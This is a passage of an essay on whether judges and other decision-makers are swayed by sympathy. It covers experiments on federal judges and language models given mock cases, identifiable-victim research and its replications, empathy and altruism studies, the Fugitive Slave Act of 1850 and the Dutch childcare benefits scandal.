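The cases in *Heart Versus Head* were about a page long, so perhaps the judges would have been more careful with a full set of legal papers. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes how the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 federal judges an appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question, taken from a real case, was whether he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

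Spamann and Klöhn gave half of the judges an earlier decision that supported the conviction and the other half one that supported overturning it. They also varied the general, who was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

When the precedent supported conviction, every judge upheld Vuković's conviction but only 40% upheld Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect. More judges upheld Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't, which fits no theory of judging and is probably an accident of having only about eight judges in each group. The precedent wasn't binding, and a judge could argue that Horvat's remorse was evidence of what he had intended. So this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with the forged visa, although it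 supports the same conclusion. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated it with 91 law students, they mostly followed the precedent and took little notice of the general's character.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They discussed the precedent or the statute, and three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision. This weakens the argument that other people can check whether someone has kept a rule, because an appeal court reading these opinions would have found ordinary legal reasoning and no sign that the general's character had affected the decisions.

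### A rule and a standard

If vague law lets judges' feelings affect their decisions, judges should be more consistent under a precise rule than under a standard. Daniel Klerman and Spamann tested this on 61 federal judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. In the case the judges were given, a woman had been badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life were valued at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

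Some of the judges sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to use the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where the standard is to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and the victim, who were friends, both lived. The accident always happened in a different state from the one where they lived, so Wyoming and South Dakota judges should have given opposite answers. The experimenters also made either the victim or the driver more likeable, for instance by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer.

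The judges followed the law 52% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Averages of the results that Posner and Saran give for each version of the case suggest a pattern behind this:

| | Correct law caps the damages | Correct law gives full damages |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (Wyoming) | 67% followed it | 88% followed it |
| Standard (South Dakota) | 26% followed it | 64% followed it |

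Judges seem to have disliked the cap and avoided it much more often under the standard. Posner and Saran think many judges found it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation, and the standard gave them "cover" to avoid the cap. They distinguish this sense of injustice from sympathy, since a judge can believe that victims deserve full compensation without liking the victim. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

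The comparison is confounded because the rule and the standard also favoured different states, so the judges may have preferred the law of the place where the accident happened. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, in which case some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion. Other mistakes had nothing to do with justice, and the most common of these was getting the victim's home state wrong. Judges can be inconsistent for other unemotional reasons too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the order of the evidence influenced how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases.

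Klerman and Spamann found no statistically significant effect of sympathy, but Posner and Saran go too far when they conclude that it didn't influence these judges. When the figures are averaged in the same way, judges applied the cap 46% of the time when the driver was the likeable one and 24% when the victim was. This gap is larger than the one between the father and the killer. With only 61 judges, it could be due to chance, but an experiment this small could also easily have missed a real effect.

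### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran gave both sets of papers to language models. In the war-crimes case, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the documents that were too long for it to read whole, then ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent supported conviction, and about three-quarters when the precedent opposed it. Its decisions did not differ significantly between Horvat and Vuković. It was therefore more formalist than the judges, though it still upheld most convictions that the precedent opposed.

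The researchers then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but usually dismissed it as irrelevant, and its decisions still did not differ significantly between the two generals. The instruction did, however, have the unwanted effect of stopping the precedent from making a difference.

The car-accident case went better still for the machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law, as Klerman and Spamann had defined it, in all 200 runs, under the rule and the standard alike. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. GPT-5's results didn't change when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly. (Running one model 200 times is more like questioning one judge 200 times than questioning 200 judges, as they acknowledge.)

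Older models did worse. Keeping feelings out of a decision evidently doesn't guarantee that it follows the law, since none of the eight models showed a sympathy effect, yet two of them followed the law only half the time. One of these, GPT-4.1, got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always used the law of the state where the friends lived.

A perfect score on one invented dispute is also weak evidence that a model's readings are stable elsewhere. Harvard Law School reports that Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of legal interpretation, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the answers changed over time and depended heavily on the training data. Two people with identical cases might get different results because a company updated its model between their hearings.

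Posner and Saran aren't sure that the models' formalism makes them better judges. The law students in the war-crimes experiment were formalists too, and the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Legal realists think judges often depart from the formal law for moral or practical reasons, and argue that these departures help the law develop and keep the public's trust. A model that learns law from published opinions learns what Posner calls the "official story", in which judges never depart from the law. He wants a human to decide cases that could go either way "so we can argue about it."

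In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Kansas cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. A strict formalist would therefore have cost the injured woman $500,000 under a law that was soon struck down. But the Kansas court openly gave reasons that other lawyers could attack, and its ruling covered every later victim in the state, whereas the judges who quietly chose Nebraska law helped one person and left the cap in place. So there is a case for applying even bad rules strictly, provided somebody else can change them. The case is much weaker where nobody can, or where those who can don't want to.

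### Manipulating a rule without touching anyone's feelings

Even a judge with no feelings could be manipulated by someone who understood the rules well enough. One method is to use a loophole, satisfying a rule's stated conditions in a way that defeats its purpose. US bankruptcy law cancels many of the debts of people who can't pay, so that they can start again. Someone who is about to file can get a new credit card, spend as much as it allows and ask the court to cancel that debt too. Congress tried to prevent this by excluding from cancellation debts that people run up through "false pretenses, a false representation, or actual fraud".

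The exception makes the trick harder, but it replaces a simple question about whether someone can pay with one about whether they were honest when they borrowed. The bankruptcy judges were much kinder to the debtor with the sick mother on that second question. Closing a loophole often means leaving something to judgment, because the people who write exceptions can't list every trick in advance. The benefits office has the same problem when it decides what counts as "good cause" for a late form.

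People can also leave the rule alone and redescribe the facts. In the drug-test case, the employer defended the test by describing a janitor as someone who might have to make electrical repairs on a ferry, though nobody had asked him to in five years. That case was invented, but *Silicon Formalism* quotes a real judge doing something similar in the South Dakota version of the car accident. Both friends lived in Nebraska, which should have settled the matter. The judge wrote that the driver's time there "may have been fluid + accidental" because the driver had been in prison. The judge then listed everything that connected the case to Kansas, including the victim's hospital treatment, the car rental and property the driver had inherited, and called the shared home state "trivial" by comparison.

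The judge may have been sincere, and Posner and Saran think the standard might permit the judge's reading. Pity is unlikely to explain the decision, which capped the damages that a former prisoner owed to a badly injured woman. In Wyoming none of these details would have mattered, because the rule there depends only on where the accident happened. A lawyer who has a respectable way to describe the client's case as a different kind of case doesn't need to arouse the judge's pity. Such redescription works best when a rule has many conditions or vague ones, which is also when feelings have the most influence.

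The most thorough way to manipulate a rule is to influence who makes it. Richard Neely, a former chief justice of West Virginia's highest court, said in the 1980s that he would keep redistributing wealth from out-of-state companies to injured local people as long as he was allowed to. He said this helped his "job security", because the plaintiffs, their families and their friends would vote to re-elect him. He may have been exaggerating for effect, but a state's highest court makes much of the state's injury law, and the companies that have to pay under that law cannot vote for the court's judges.

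In 1789, Congress let federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states to guard against local bias. This protects outsiders from hostile local judges but not from hostile local rules, because federal judges generally have to apply state law in these cases. Even a scrupulous federal judge with no ties to West Virginia's voters would generally have to apply a rule written by the state judge those voters favoured.

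Feelings can get into a rule in the same way. Maroney notes that well-funded lawyers who bring test cases pick plaintiffs who look innocent and good. If the strip-search case had been a test case, a lawyer would have chosen the student. Once she had won, later judges would have had to apply the precedent to the man with the razor blade, however little they felt for him. That might well be good here, but prosecutors and governments can pick test cases too, and they will look for the most repulsive defendant available.

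### What a written rule secures

A written rule does limit how far a person can act on a feeling. The judges who pitied the father could read one phrase of a forgery law in his favour, but they couldn't award him the money for the transplant. The judges who feared the killer couldn't sentence him for murders he hadn't yet committed. When a rule narrows the question someone has to decide, there is less to gain by appealing to that person's feelings.

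Within those limits, a rule doesn't ensure that people in the same position are treated the same, or that the reasons an official gives are the ones that determined the decision. Requiring written reasons isn't enough to fix this, as the war-crimes judges showed. Comparing many decisions would reveal more, and asking officials to picture everyone the ruling will affect might too, if the strip-search result holds up.

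A clear rule also works only if the people applying it are willing to follow it. Wyoming's rule was very clear, but when it would have cut the injured woman's damages, a third of the judges didn't apply it. The groups were tiny, so the exact figure means little. Some of those judges may have misread the papers in the time they had, and others probably understood the rule but thought the result was wrong.

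## How far empathy distorts moral choices

The judges in those experiments had a law to apply, but people outside court often don't. Someone choosing between two charities, or two patients, may have little to go on except a stronger feeling for one of them. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think people should distrust that feeling, and that moral decisions would be better with much less empathy.

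### The case against empathy

Bloom thinks people identify most easily with a single person, especially one who seems like them. One of his examples is "Baby Jessica", a one-year-old who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000. *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (Peterson, 2017), which sets out Bloom's and Prinz's arguments to answer them, reports Bloom's complaint that the money went to the girl and her family and not to the rescue. Bloom also compares the huge coverage of an American teenager who disappeared in Aruba in 2005 with the much smaller coverage of the genocide then under way in Darfur.

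Prinz agrees that empathy favours people who are close or similar to us, and he doubts that training can change this. He compares the attempt to riding a bicycle across the ocean, since empathy "is designed for local travel".

Bloom adds that politicians can exploit this. His example is the anti-immigrant feeling around the 2016 US presidential race, when candidates could encourage voters to identify with people like themselves at the expense of everyone else. He also thinks empathy can make people vengeful, because the more vividly they imagine what a victim went through, the more they may want to hurt whoever they blame for it.

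Bloom and Prinz say that people don't need empathy to be moral. They point out that people with Asperger's syndrome often find empathy difficult but can still live by moral principles. Prinz thinks anger is a better motive for moral action than empathy, which is in tension with Bloom's worry about vengeance.

Critics argue that empathy is partial, easily manipulated and unnecessary. Bloom objects to sharing other people's pain, not to concern for them, but many of the experiments that he and Prinz cite don't separate the two.

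### Moving a sick child up the list

The psychologist Daniel Batson has argued for decades that what he calls empathic concern sometimes leads people to help others for the others' sake. In 1995, he and his colleagues tested whether empathic concern could also make people unfair.

In one experiment, each participant acted as a supervisor and assigned other participants to tasks. Some supervisors read a message from one worker, Participant C, who was going through a hard time, and the experimenters led some of these readers to feel for C. Those supervisors were significantly more likely to favour C, while the rest mostly assigned the tasks fairly. But the supervisors who favoured C agreed with everyone else that this was less fair and less moral, so they seem to have acted against their own judgment.

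The second experiment is the one Prinz relies on. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill child invented by the researchers. She was on a waiting list for a drug that could make her life more comfortable but couldn't cure her. Participants could move her up the list, but the experimenters warned them that this would push back other children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill.

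Before the interview, the experimenters told some participants to stay objective and others to "imagine how the child who is interviewed feels". Peterson reports that 73% of those who imagined her feelings moved her up the list. Only a minority of the other participants did.

This is good evidence that empathy can lead people to do something wrong. Nearly everyone accepts that sicker children should come first, and most of these participants ignored that after one sentence of instruction. The sample was fairly small and consisted of American undergraduates, though, and the set-up favoured Sheri. She had a name and a voice, and the other children had neither. Nobody asked participants to imagine how a sicker child would feel on losing a place to her, and it would be useful to know what they would have done then. (The judges who had to think about everyone in the jail became less generous to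 the student they liked.)

Bloom also may not be able to use this result to defend compassion against empathy. Batson's team checked participants' feelings by asking how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. Peterson notes that these feelings are different from feeling what Sheri felt, and that Prinz himself approves of them. Any evidence the experiment provides against shared pain counts at least as much against sympathy.

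### One hungry child or millions

Baby Jessica is also the standard example of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to people who appear only as a number. In an experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave more to build a house for a poor family when the charity said it had already chosen the family than when it said it would choose one later. Neither group learned which family it was.

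The most famous demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Researchers paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then read a letter from the charity Save the Children and could donate any of the five dollars. Some letters gave statistics, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that the money would go to her.

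In the first study, with 121 people, half of them also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the third study, with 159 people, some of the letters about Rokia included the statistics as well. The average donations were:

| | Statistics only | Rokia only | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 | |
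| First study, after the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 | |
| Third study | $1.14 | $2.38 | $1.43 |

The lesson made people's giving more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. In a fourth study, people who had just done some arithmetic gave her less than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby". Neither exercise changed what people gave in response to statistics. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking can weaken sympathy for one victim but does not easily create it for millions.

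Small and colleagues attributed the gap in donations to feeling, but their evidence for this was mixed. In the first study, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, though on average they gave about 75% more. Feelings and donations were more closely related among the people who saw Rokia's letter without the lesson. A simpler possibility is that people thought $5 would make a real difference to one girl and none to a famine. Small and colleagues accept that this may have played some part, but they don't think it explains why a lesson about the effect, or some arithmetic, would reduce giving to Rokia.

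*Compassion Fade* describes a study in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or eight, with the same total needed in both cases. People reported more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group, even when the group was identified too. One explanation is that people see an individual as a coherent whole and give them closer attention.

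### The failed replications

These findings have not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication, by Maier, Wong and Feldman in 2024, which found no identifiable victim effect. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and the confidence interval ruled out all but a very small effect. Its participants only said what they would give, whereas those in Pennsylvania gave real money.

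Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, also with hypothetical donations. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give some of it to save one child or eight, with or without names, ages and a photograph. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details had a detectable effect on donations, or on how distressed or sympathetic participants felt.

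Hypothetical money is an obvious weakness because being generous with it costs nothing. Participants in the second replication offered about $3 on average, and many offered all $5, which left little room for a sadder story to raise the total. But the original experiment also used hypothetical donations, and the effect appeared with only about 120 people. Kogut and Ritov found it again with real money in a separate experiment.

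The best test with real money agrees with the replications. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent appeals to 25,797 of a charity's past donors. A letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than one about statistical victims. Past donors may not need much persuading, so the effect could be larger among people who have never given. But UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that a review of replications reached the same conclusion about field experiments generally.

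Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. At that size, the appeal people saw would explain about 0.25% of the differences in how much they helped. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results with a method that tries to correct for journals' preference for positive findings, and the correlation fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull a real effect towards zero, so its estimate doesn't prove there is no effect. The objection is reasonable, but even the uncorrected correlation is far too small to support the claims Bloom and others have based on it.

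Identifying a victim may affect what people feel without making them more generous. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture of a child aroused more emotion but didn't make people more willing to donate. In another, a personal letter from parents about their child's cancer aroused more emotion than a description of the hospital's work, but made people less willing to donate. The feelings people report are therefore a poor measure of how far empathy distorts their choices.

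Baby Jessica did receive the $700,000, but Bloom chose her case because of the money, and most children whose photographs appear in charity appeals never attract nearly as much. Her case shows that the public sometimes becomes captivated by one victim, not that a name and a face usually have this effect. Television coverage probably contributed a lot to the public's response.

Favouring one victim may not always be wrong, either. Peterson says the choice between giving $80 to one sick child and giving $10 to each of eight depends on what the money can do. Unlike Sheri, nobody in these experiments jumped a queue.

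### Similar people, small children and foreigners

Separate evidence suggests that empathy favours similar people. In 1981, Batson and colleagues had female students watch another student who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Some were led to believe that she was a lot like them. These students were more likely than the others to offer to take her place, and most of them did so even when they were free to leave. There is nothing wrong with offering to take someone else's shocks, but whether a person gets such help shouldn't depend on sharing the helper's tastes.

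Batson later came to think that similarity matters less than this suggests. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes an experiment in which women at the University of Kansas read about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was described as a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

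Batson suggests that concern for strangers grew out of parents' care for their young, and that people can extend it to anyone whose welfare they value. This counters the claim that empathy is only a disguised interest in people like oneself, but it doesn't make empathy impartial. People may feel more empathy for a dog than for a 20-year-old with a broken leg who needs help just as much.

In a reply to Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal argues that identification comes before empathy. He compares identification to a door that is always open to family and friends but may be closed to outsiders. He also cites research in which mice became more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if they knew it. Batson answers that he and de Waal mean different things by empathy, because people can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim who isn't feeling anything.

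Race can make a difference too. Xu and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of white and Chinese participants as they watched videos of faces being pricked with a needle. Activity associated with empathy for pain was stronger when the face belonged to someone of the participant's own race. But its strength didn't match participants' answers to an empathy questionnaire, and as Peterson points out, the experiment didn't require them to help anyone.

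The large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment measured intention to help. In some versions, participants learned whether the sick children were American or Russian. The American participants offered less to the Russian children and reported less distress and sympathy for them. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but clearer than any effect of seeing one child or knowing a name.

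Empathy is partial. People favour their own group and the person they have been asked to imagine, and Batson's waiting-list study shows that this can lead to serious unfairness. The evidence Bloom made famous, the special pull of a single named victim, now looks weaker and unreliable. It is also unclear how much of the partiality comes from empathy itself. If people feel less for Russian children because they already value them less, suppressing empathy would leave that preference in place, and they could still find reasons to act on it.

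### How easily empathy is steered

Batson's second experiment may be more worrying as evidence of manipulation than of partiality. An instruction to imagine Sheri's feelings was enough to sway participants, without threatening them, lying about the other children or hiding the rule. Advertisers and politicians have much more time and can choose which feelings to ask people to imagine.

Peterson sees this flexibility as the main defence of empathy. He thinks Bloom's and Prinz's argument works only if empathy is a fixed trait, since nobody would need to suppress it if they could improve it. He cites research in which patients rated doctors as more empathic after the doctors were trained in empathy, and a study in which children who read Harry Potter novels became more positive towards stigmatised groups. In an experiment by Klimecki and colleagues, people who had practised resonating with others'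 suffering felt worse when they watched distressing videos, while training in compassion brought back positive feelings. Bloom cites this experiment because it separates empathy from compassion, but it also shows that training can change both.

Peterson is right that empathy isn't fixed, but that doesn't answer the charge that it is easily steered. Propaganda can presumably narrow people's empathy if novels can widen it. Anyone who trains people's feelings has to decide whom they should feel more for, which requires some idea of fairness. Hume's general point of view, in which people consider everyone affected, supplies one. But someone who already knows that the sicker children should go first could follow the waiting list without having their empathy trained.

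People who reason carefully, as Bloom might recommend in response, can still be misled by false information or a clever description of the facts. Sympathy also isn't always short-sighted. Batson mentions experiments by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help would bring a short-term benefit, but some participants knew it might also do long-term harm. Among those participants, people who felt more concern gave less help, which is hard to explain if sympathy just makes people give whatever brings immediate relief.

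The evidence on vengeance is weaker. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and this anger accounted for their harsher punishment of the identified one. This makes it plausible that a vivid culprit provokes harsher punishment, but the experiment varied what people knew about the wrongdoer, not how much they empathised with a victim. Testing Bloom's claim would require varying that empathy.

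Manipulators can also use their own empathy. Batson notes that a chess player or negotiator may imagine an opponent's point of view to beat them. A swindler who can tell exactly what will move a particular clerk is probably good at imagining other people's points of view, even if the swindler feels no concern for them.

The charge that empathy is easily steered is therefore largely justified, at least for single decisions made soon after hearing one side. This is a more serious problem than a consistent bias, such as always favouring children, which is at least predictable. Someone who sympathises with whoever spoke last can end up serving almost anyone. The best protection is to hear from the people who will lose out before deciding. When that isn't possible, a decision-maker has good reason to trust a queue more than their own sympathy.

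### Whether people could do without it

If empathy does little except distort moral choices, people who are unusually good at helping strangers should have less of it, or at least not benefit from having more. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2025). They studied 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, mostly by giving money, and 65 people who had donated an organ, usually a kidney, to a stranger. They compared both groups with 176 people who belonged to neither group.

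The effective altruists said they gave away 15.5% of their income on average and the organ donors 10.5%, and both groups said they volunteered more than the comparison group. In one task, participants chose between a small reward for themselves and a larger one for someone else, who could be anyone from a close friend to a stranger. Both groups of altruists chose the other person's reward more often than the comparison group did. They also gave more to the more effective charities in a task where participants divided money between more and less effective ones.

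Effective altruists scored higher than ordinary people on problems that require careful reasoning, but were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Organ donors reported more concern for others. The donors did worse than ordinary people on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but better on a harder set of reasoning problems.

Law and colleagues then looked within each group, using one overall score for empathy and one for reasoning. In all three groups, more empathic people were more impartial in their attitudes to helping distant strangers. Among both kinds of altruist, people who scored higher on either empathy or reasoning gave more to effective charities. Higher empathy was never associated with significantly less helping, but effective altruists and ordinary people who scored higher on reasoning gave away a smaller share of their income.

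The results were less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The researchers examined seven measures of helping in each of three groups. They report that empathy significantly predicted more helping in nine of these 21 combinations and reasoning did in seven, with each adjusted for the other. The study included only 65 organ donors, so it could easily have missed real relationships in that group. Among ordinary people, better reasoning was associated with a stronger preference for effective charities only when empathy was also high, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

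More importantly, the study measured participants' existing empathy, so it can't show that empathy made anyone impartial. Years of helping strangers may have made some participants more concerned about others. Upbringing or religion could have increased both empathy and helping. People who like to think of themselves as caring might also give caring answers to every questionnaire. Effective altruists, whom the researchers recruited partly through the movement's own online channels, would have known which charities the movement considers effective. To find out whether empathy makes people impartial, researchers would have to change people's empathy and then give them a choice between someone close and a stranger in greater need.

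The empathy score is also not quite what Bloom is criticising. It combined concern for others with the ability to recognise one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits. Someone could score highly without feeling other people's pain, by being kind, self-aware and not callous. (The manuscript lists the same measure of concern as part of the reasoning score too. This is probably a misprint for a reasoning questionnaire, but if it isn't, the two scores overlap.)

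The study is compatible with Bloom's view that people can do without sharing others' pain, provided they still care. The effective altruists helped strangers a great deal without being unusually empathic, which supports his view. But the study counts against the stronger claim that every kind of empathy gets in the way of impartial helping, because the organ donors had plenty of concern for others and gave a kidney to a stranger.

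Whether people can do without empathy depends on the task. A hospital can run a waiting list without anyone imagining how the patients feel, and probably should. People with little ability to share others' feelings can keep promises, treat others fairly and give to good causes. But someone has to care about the patients enough to set up the list and to change it when it leaves the wrong people waiting. Small and colleagues found that people who thought harder about Rokia kept their money instead of redirecting it to the millions of other hungry people.

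## What happens when officials apply a harmful rule strictly

Officials who won't listen to appeals are hard to manipulate, but if the rule they apply is harmful, many of the people they ignore are telling the truth. In the 1850s, American judges who hated slavery sent people back into it because the law required it. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax office drove thousands of families into debt over small faults in their paperwork, and for years the country's highest administrative court held that the law allowed nothing else.

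### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

The US Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery in other states. A 1793 law let owners recapture them with the help of local magistrates. Some northern states then forbade their magistrates to help, and in 1850 Congress gave the job to federal officials called commissioners.

Under section 6 of the *Fugitive Slave Act*, an owner or agent could get a warrant for an alleged fugitive, or seize the person without one, and go before a commissioner. If the owner's proof satisfied the commissioner, he issued a certificate that allowed the owner to take the person away by force. The Act made this certificate "conclusive" and barred the alleged fugitive from testifying. The procedure therefore excluded facts as well as appeals to pity, since a free man seized by mistake couldn't testify that the slave-catchers had the wrong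 person.

A commissioner earned ten dollars for granting a certificate and, according to *The Fugitives from Justice Act, 1850*, five for refusing one. Marshals who wouldn't carry out a warrant faced a fine of $1,000, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison.

### Thomas Sims in Boston

Thomas Sims escaped from slavery in Georgia and reached Boston in 1851. He was arrested on 3 April, according to the Commonwealth Museum's *Fever Pitch*. Seven weeks earlier a crowd had burst into the courthouse and freed another fugitive, Shadrach Minkins, so the authorities guarded Sims closely. Abolitionists piled mattresses under a courthouse window, hoping he would jump, but the plan failed.

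Sims's lawyers asked the highest court in Massachusetts for a writ of habeas corpus, which would have brought him before its judges so they could decide whether his detention was lawful. The chief justice, Lemuel Shaw, abhorred slavery, as American Heritage's *The Fugitive* (2026) notes. The lawyers argued that only a judge with a secure post and a fixed salary could decide whether a man was a slave. Later that day, one of them added that Sims should have a jury. The court unanimously refused the writ that same day.

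In *Sims's Case* (1851), Shaw began by arguing that if the states had never united, slaves would have kept escaping across the border and owners would have kept chasing them until the states went to war. He saw the fugitive clause as in effect a peace treaty, without which there would have been no union. He compared it to the treaties under which the young United States paid tribute to pirates on the Barbary coast. Paying them encouraged piracy, but he thought nobody would doubt the duty to keep such a treaty while it lasted.

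Shaw then turned to precedent. The law of 1793 had also given these decisions to officials who weren't proper judges, and courts in several states and the US Supreme Court had upheld it. He admitted that the lawyers' argument would be "entitled to very grave consideration" if the question were new, but he thought that ignoring the earlier decisions would be "a dereliction of official duty". He conceded that the lawyer had put the point about a jury in a new form, but said that familiar principles answered it and that the case urgently needed a decision.

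Sims also petitioned the state legislature for a jury trial, signing with an X. His lawyer, Robert Rantoul, argued before the commissioner, George T. Curtis, that no official could act under an unconstitutional law. Curtis overruled the objections, according to The Liberator Files' *Proceedings in Sims Case*. Three hundred armed police and marshals took Sims to the ship that carried him back to slavery, according to The Lost Museum Archive's *Police conveying Sims to the vessel*. He escaped again in 1863 and, according to Wikipedia, received a post in the US Department of Justice in 1877.

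### Why the judges obeyed

In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover asked what judges should do when they have to apply a law they think unjust, a problem he called the moral-formal dilemma. He studied judges who opposed slavery and reached the "very tentative" conclusion, quoted in a VQR review, that they "almost uniformly applied the legal rules" and were very reluctant to adopt new legal arguments that might have helped.

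Cover noticed that these judges tended to raise the stakes of obeying the law, to describe it as more mechanical than it was, and to place the responsibility elsewhere. Shaw did all of this. He set Sims's liberty against a war between the states, treated a question that he admitted was serious as closed, and traced the duty to return fugitives to a bargain made in 1787. (His fear of war was reasonable, since the Civil War began ten years later.)

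In 1859 Joseph Swan, the chief justice of Ohio, admitted that if a frightened slave begged him for protection, he might forget the law and hide him. But if he went to prison for it and had to judge his own case, he hoped to have "the moral courage" to say, "The prisoner, must be remanded" (quoted in Bunk). Swan distrusted his sympathy, as Huck Finn did, but he meant to overrule it when he sat as a judge.

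A judge who thought the Act immoral could have resigned. Resigning would not have threatened anyone's legal rights, though a less scrupulous judge might have taken the post. He could also have lied about what the law meant, or openly refused to apply it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declared the Act unconstitutional in 1854, but the US Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1859.

Judges who read the law strictly returned some people to slavery, but they could sometimes free others without defying the law. In an 1834 case described in VQR, a court in the District of Columbia freed someone because the law required a list of imported slaves by name and sex, and the list said only "Jo". Shaw himself had ruled that slaves whose owners brought them into Massachusetts went free, because they hadn't escaped and so the clause about fugitives didn't cover them. He refused to extend the owners' rights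 "a line beyond" what the Constitution gave them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed Cover's book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, replied that the law was less clear than Cover supposed. Dworkin thought the Constitution's commitments to individual freedom and fair procedure gave the judges good legal grounds for deciding the other way, so their mistake was partly legal. He probably overstates this for a state judge like Shaw, who was bound by the Supreme Court's decisions. But Shaw's own opinion shows that the law was open to argument. He quoted an English judge's view that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law (statute or settled custom) could support it. On that principle, the court could at least have spent more than an afternoon considering whether a man should lose his liberty without a jury.

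Levinson and Graber, in *Justice Accused at 45* (2022), question how timeless Cover's themes are. They call his book "a work of the Great Society", the period of liberal reform in the 1960s. Someone who had watched courts extend civil rights could easily picture a judge's conscience as better than the law. A judge's conscience can just as well be worse than the law, and officials who obey bad laws often say so in their defence.

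### How a missing €300 could cost a Dutch family €10,000

Under the Dutch system, which began in 2005, the state paid an allowance towards the cost of childcare, parents paid the rest, and the tax office checked their records afterwards, sometimes five years later. In 2004 the government's legal advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases, but the cabinet refused. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, the cabinet in effect argued that the tax office had so many payments to make that it should "operate like a machine".

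The legal scholar Michiel Scheltema gave an example with simplified figures from a real court case. A family receives €10,000 for childcare and has to contribute €1,300 of its own. The children receive the care and the childcare centre receives the full €11,300, but the parents can prove only €1,000 of their share, perhaps because they paid the last €300 in cash and lost the receipt.

The tax office set the allowance at zero and demanded the whole €10,000 back. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the missing money, the family would have kept about 97% of it and repaid roughly €265. A missing signature could also lead the office to reclaim the full allowance. The poorest families received the largest allowances, so they usually faced the largest debts.

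Families who couldn't pay could apply for a repayment plan that matched their income, unless the tax office thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence. In that case they had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which would be about €417 a month for Scheltema's family. If the office found a similar fault in three years' records, the family would owe €30,000, or €1,250 a month.

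The tax office decided that a mother named Gerda had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), penalties then raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her and her husband's two daughters into care.

### From a strict choice to a strict law

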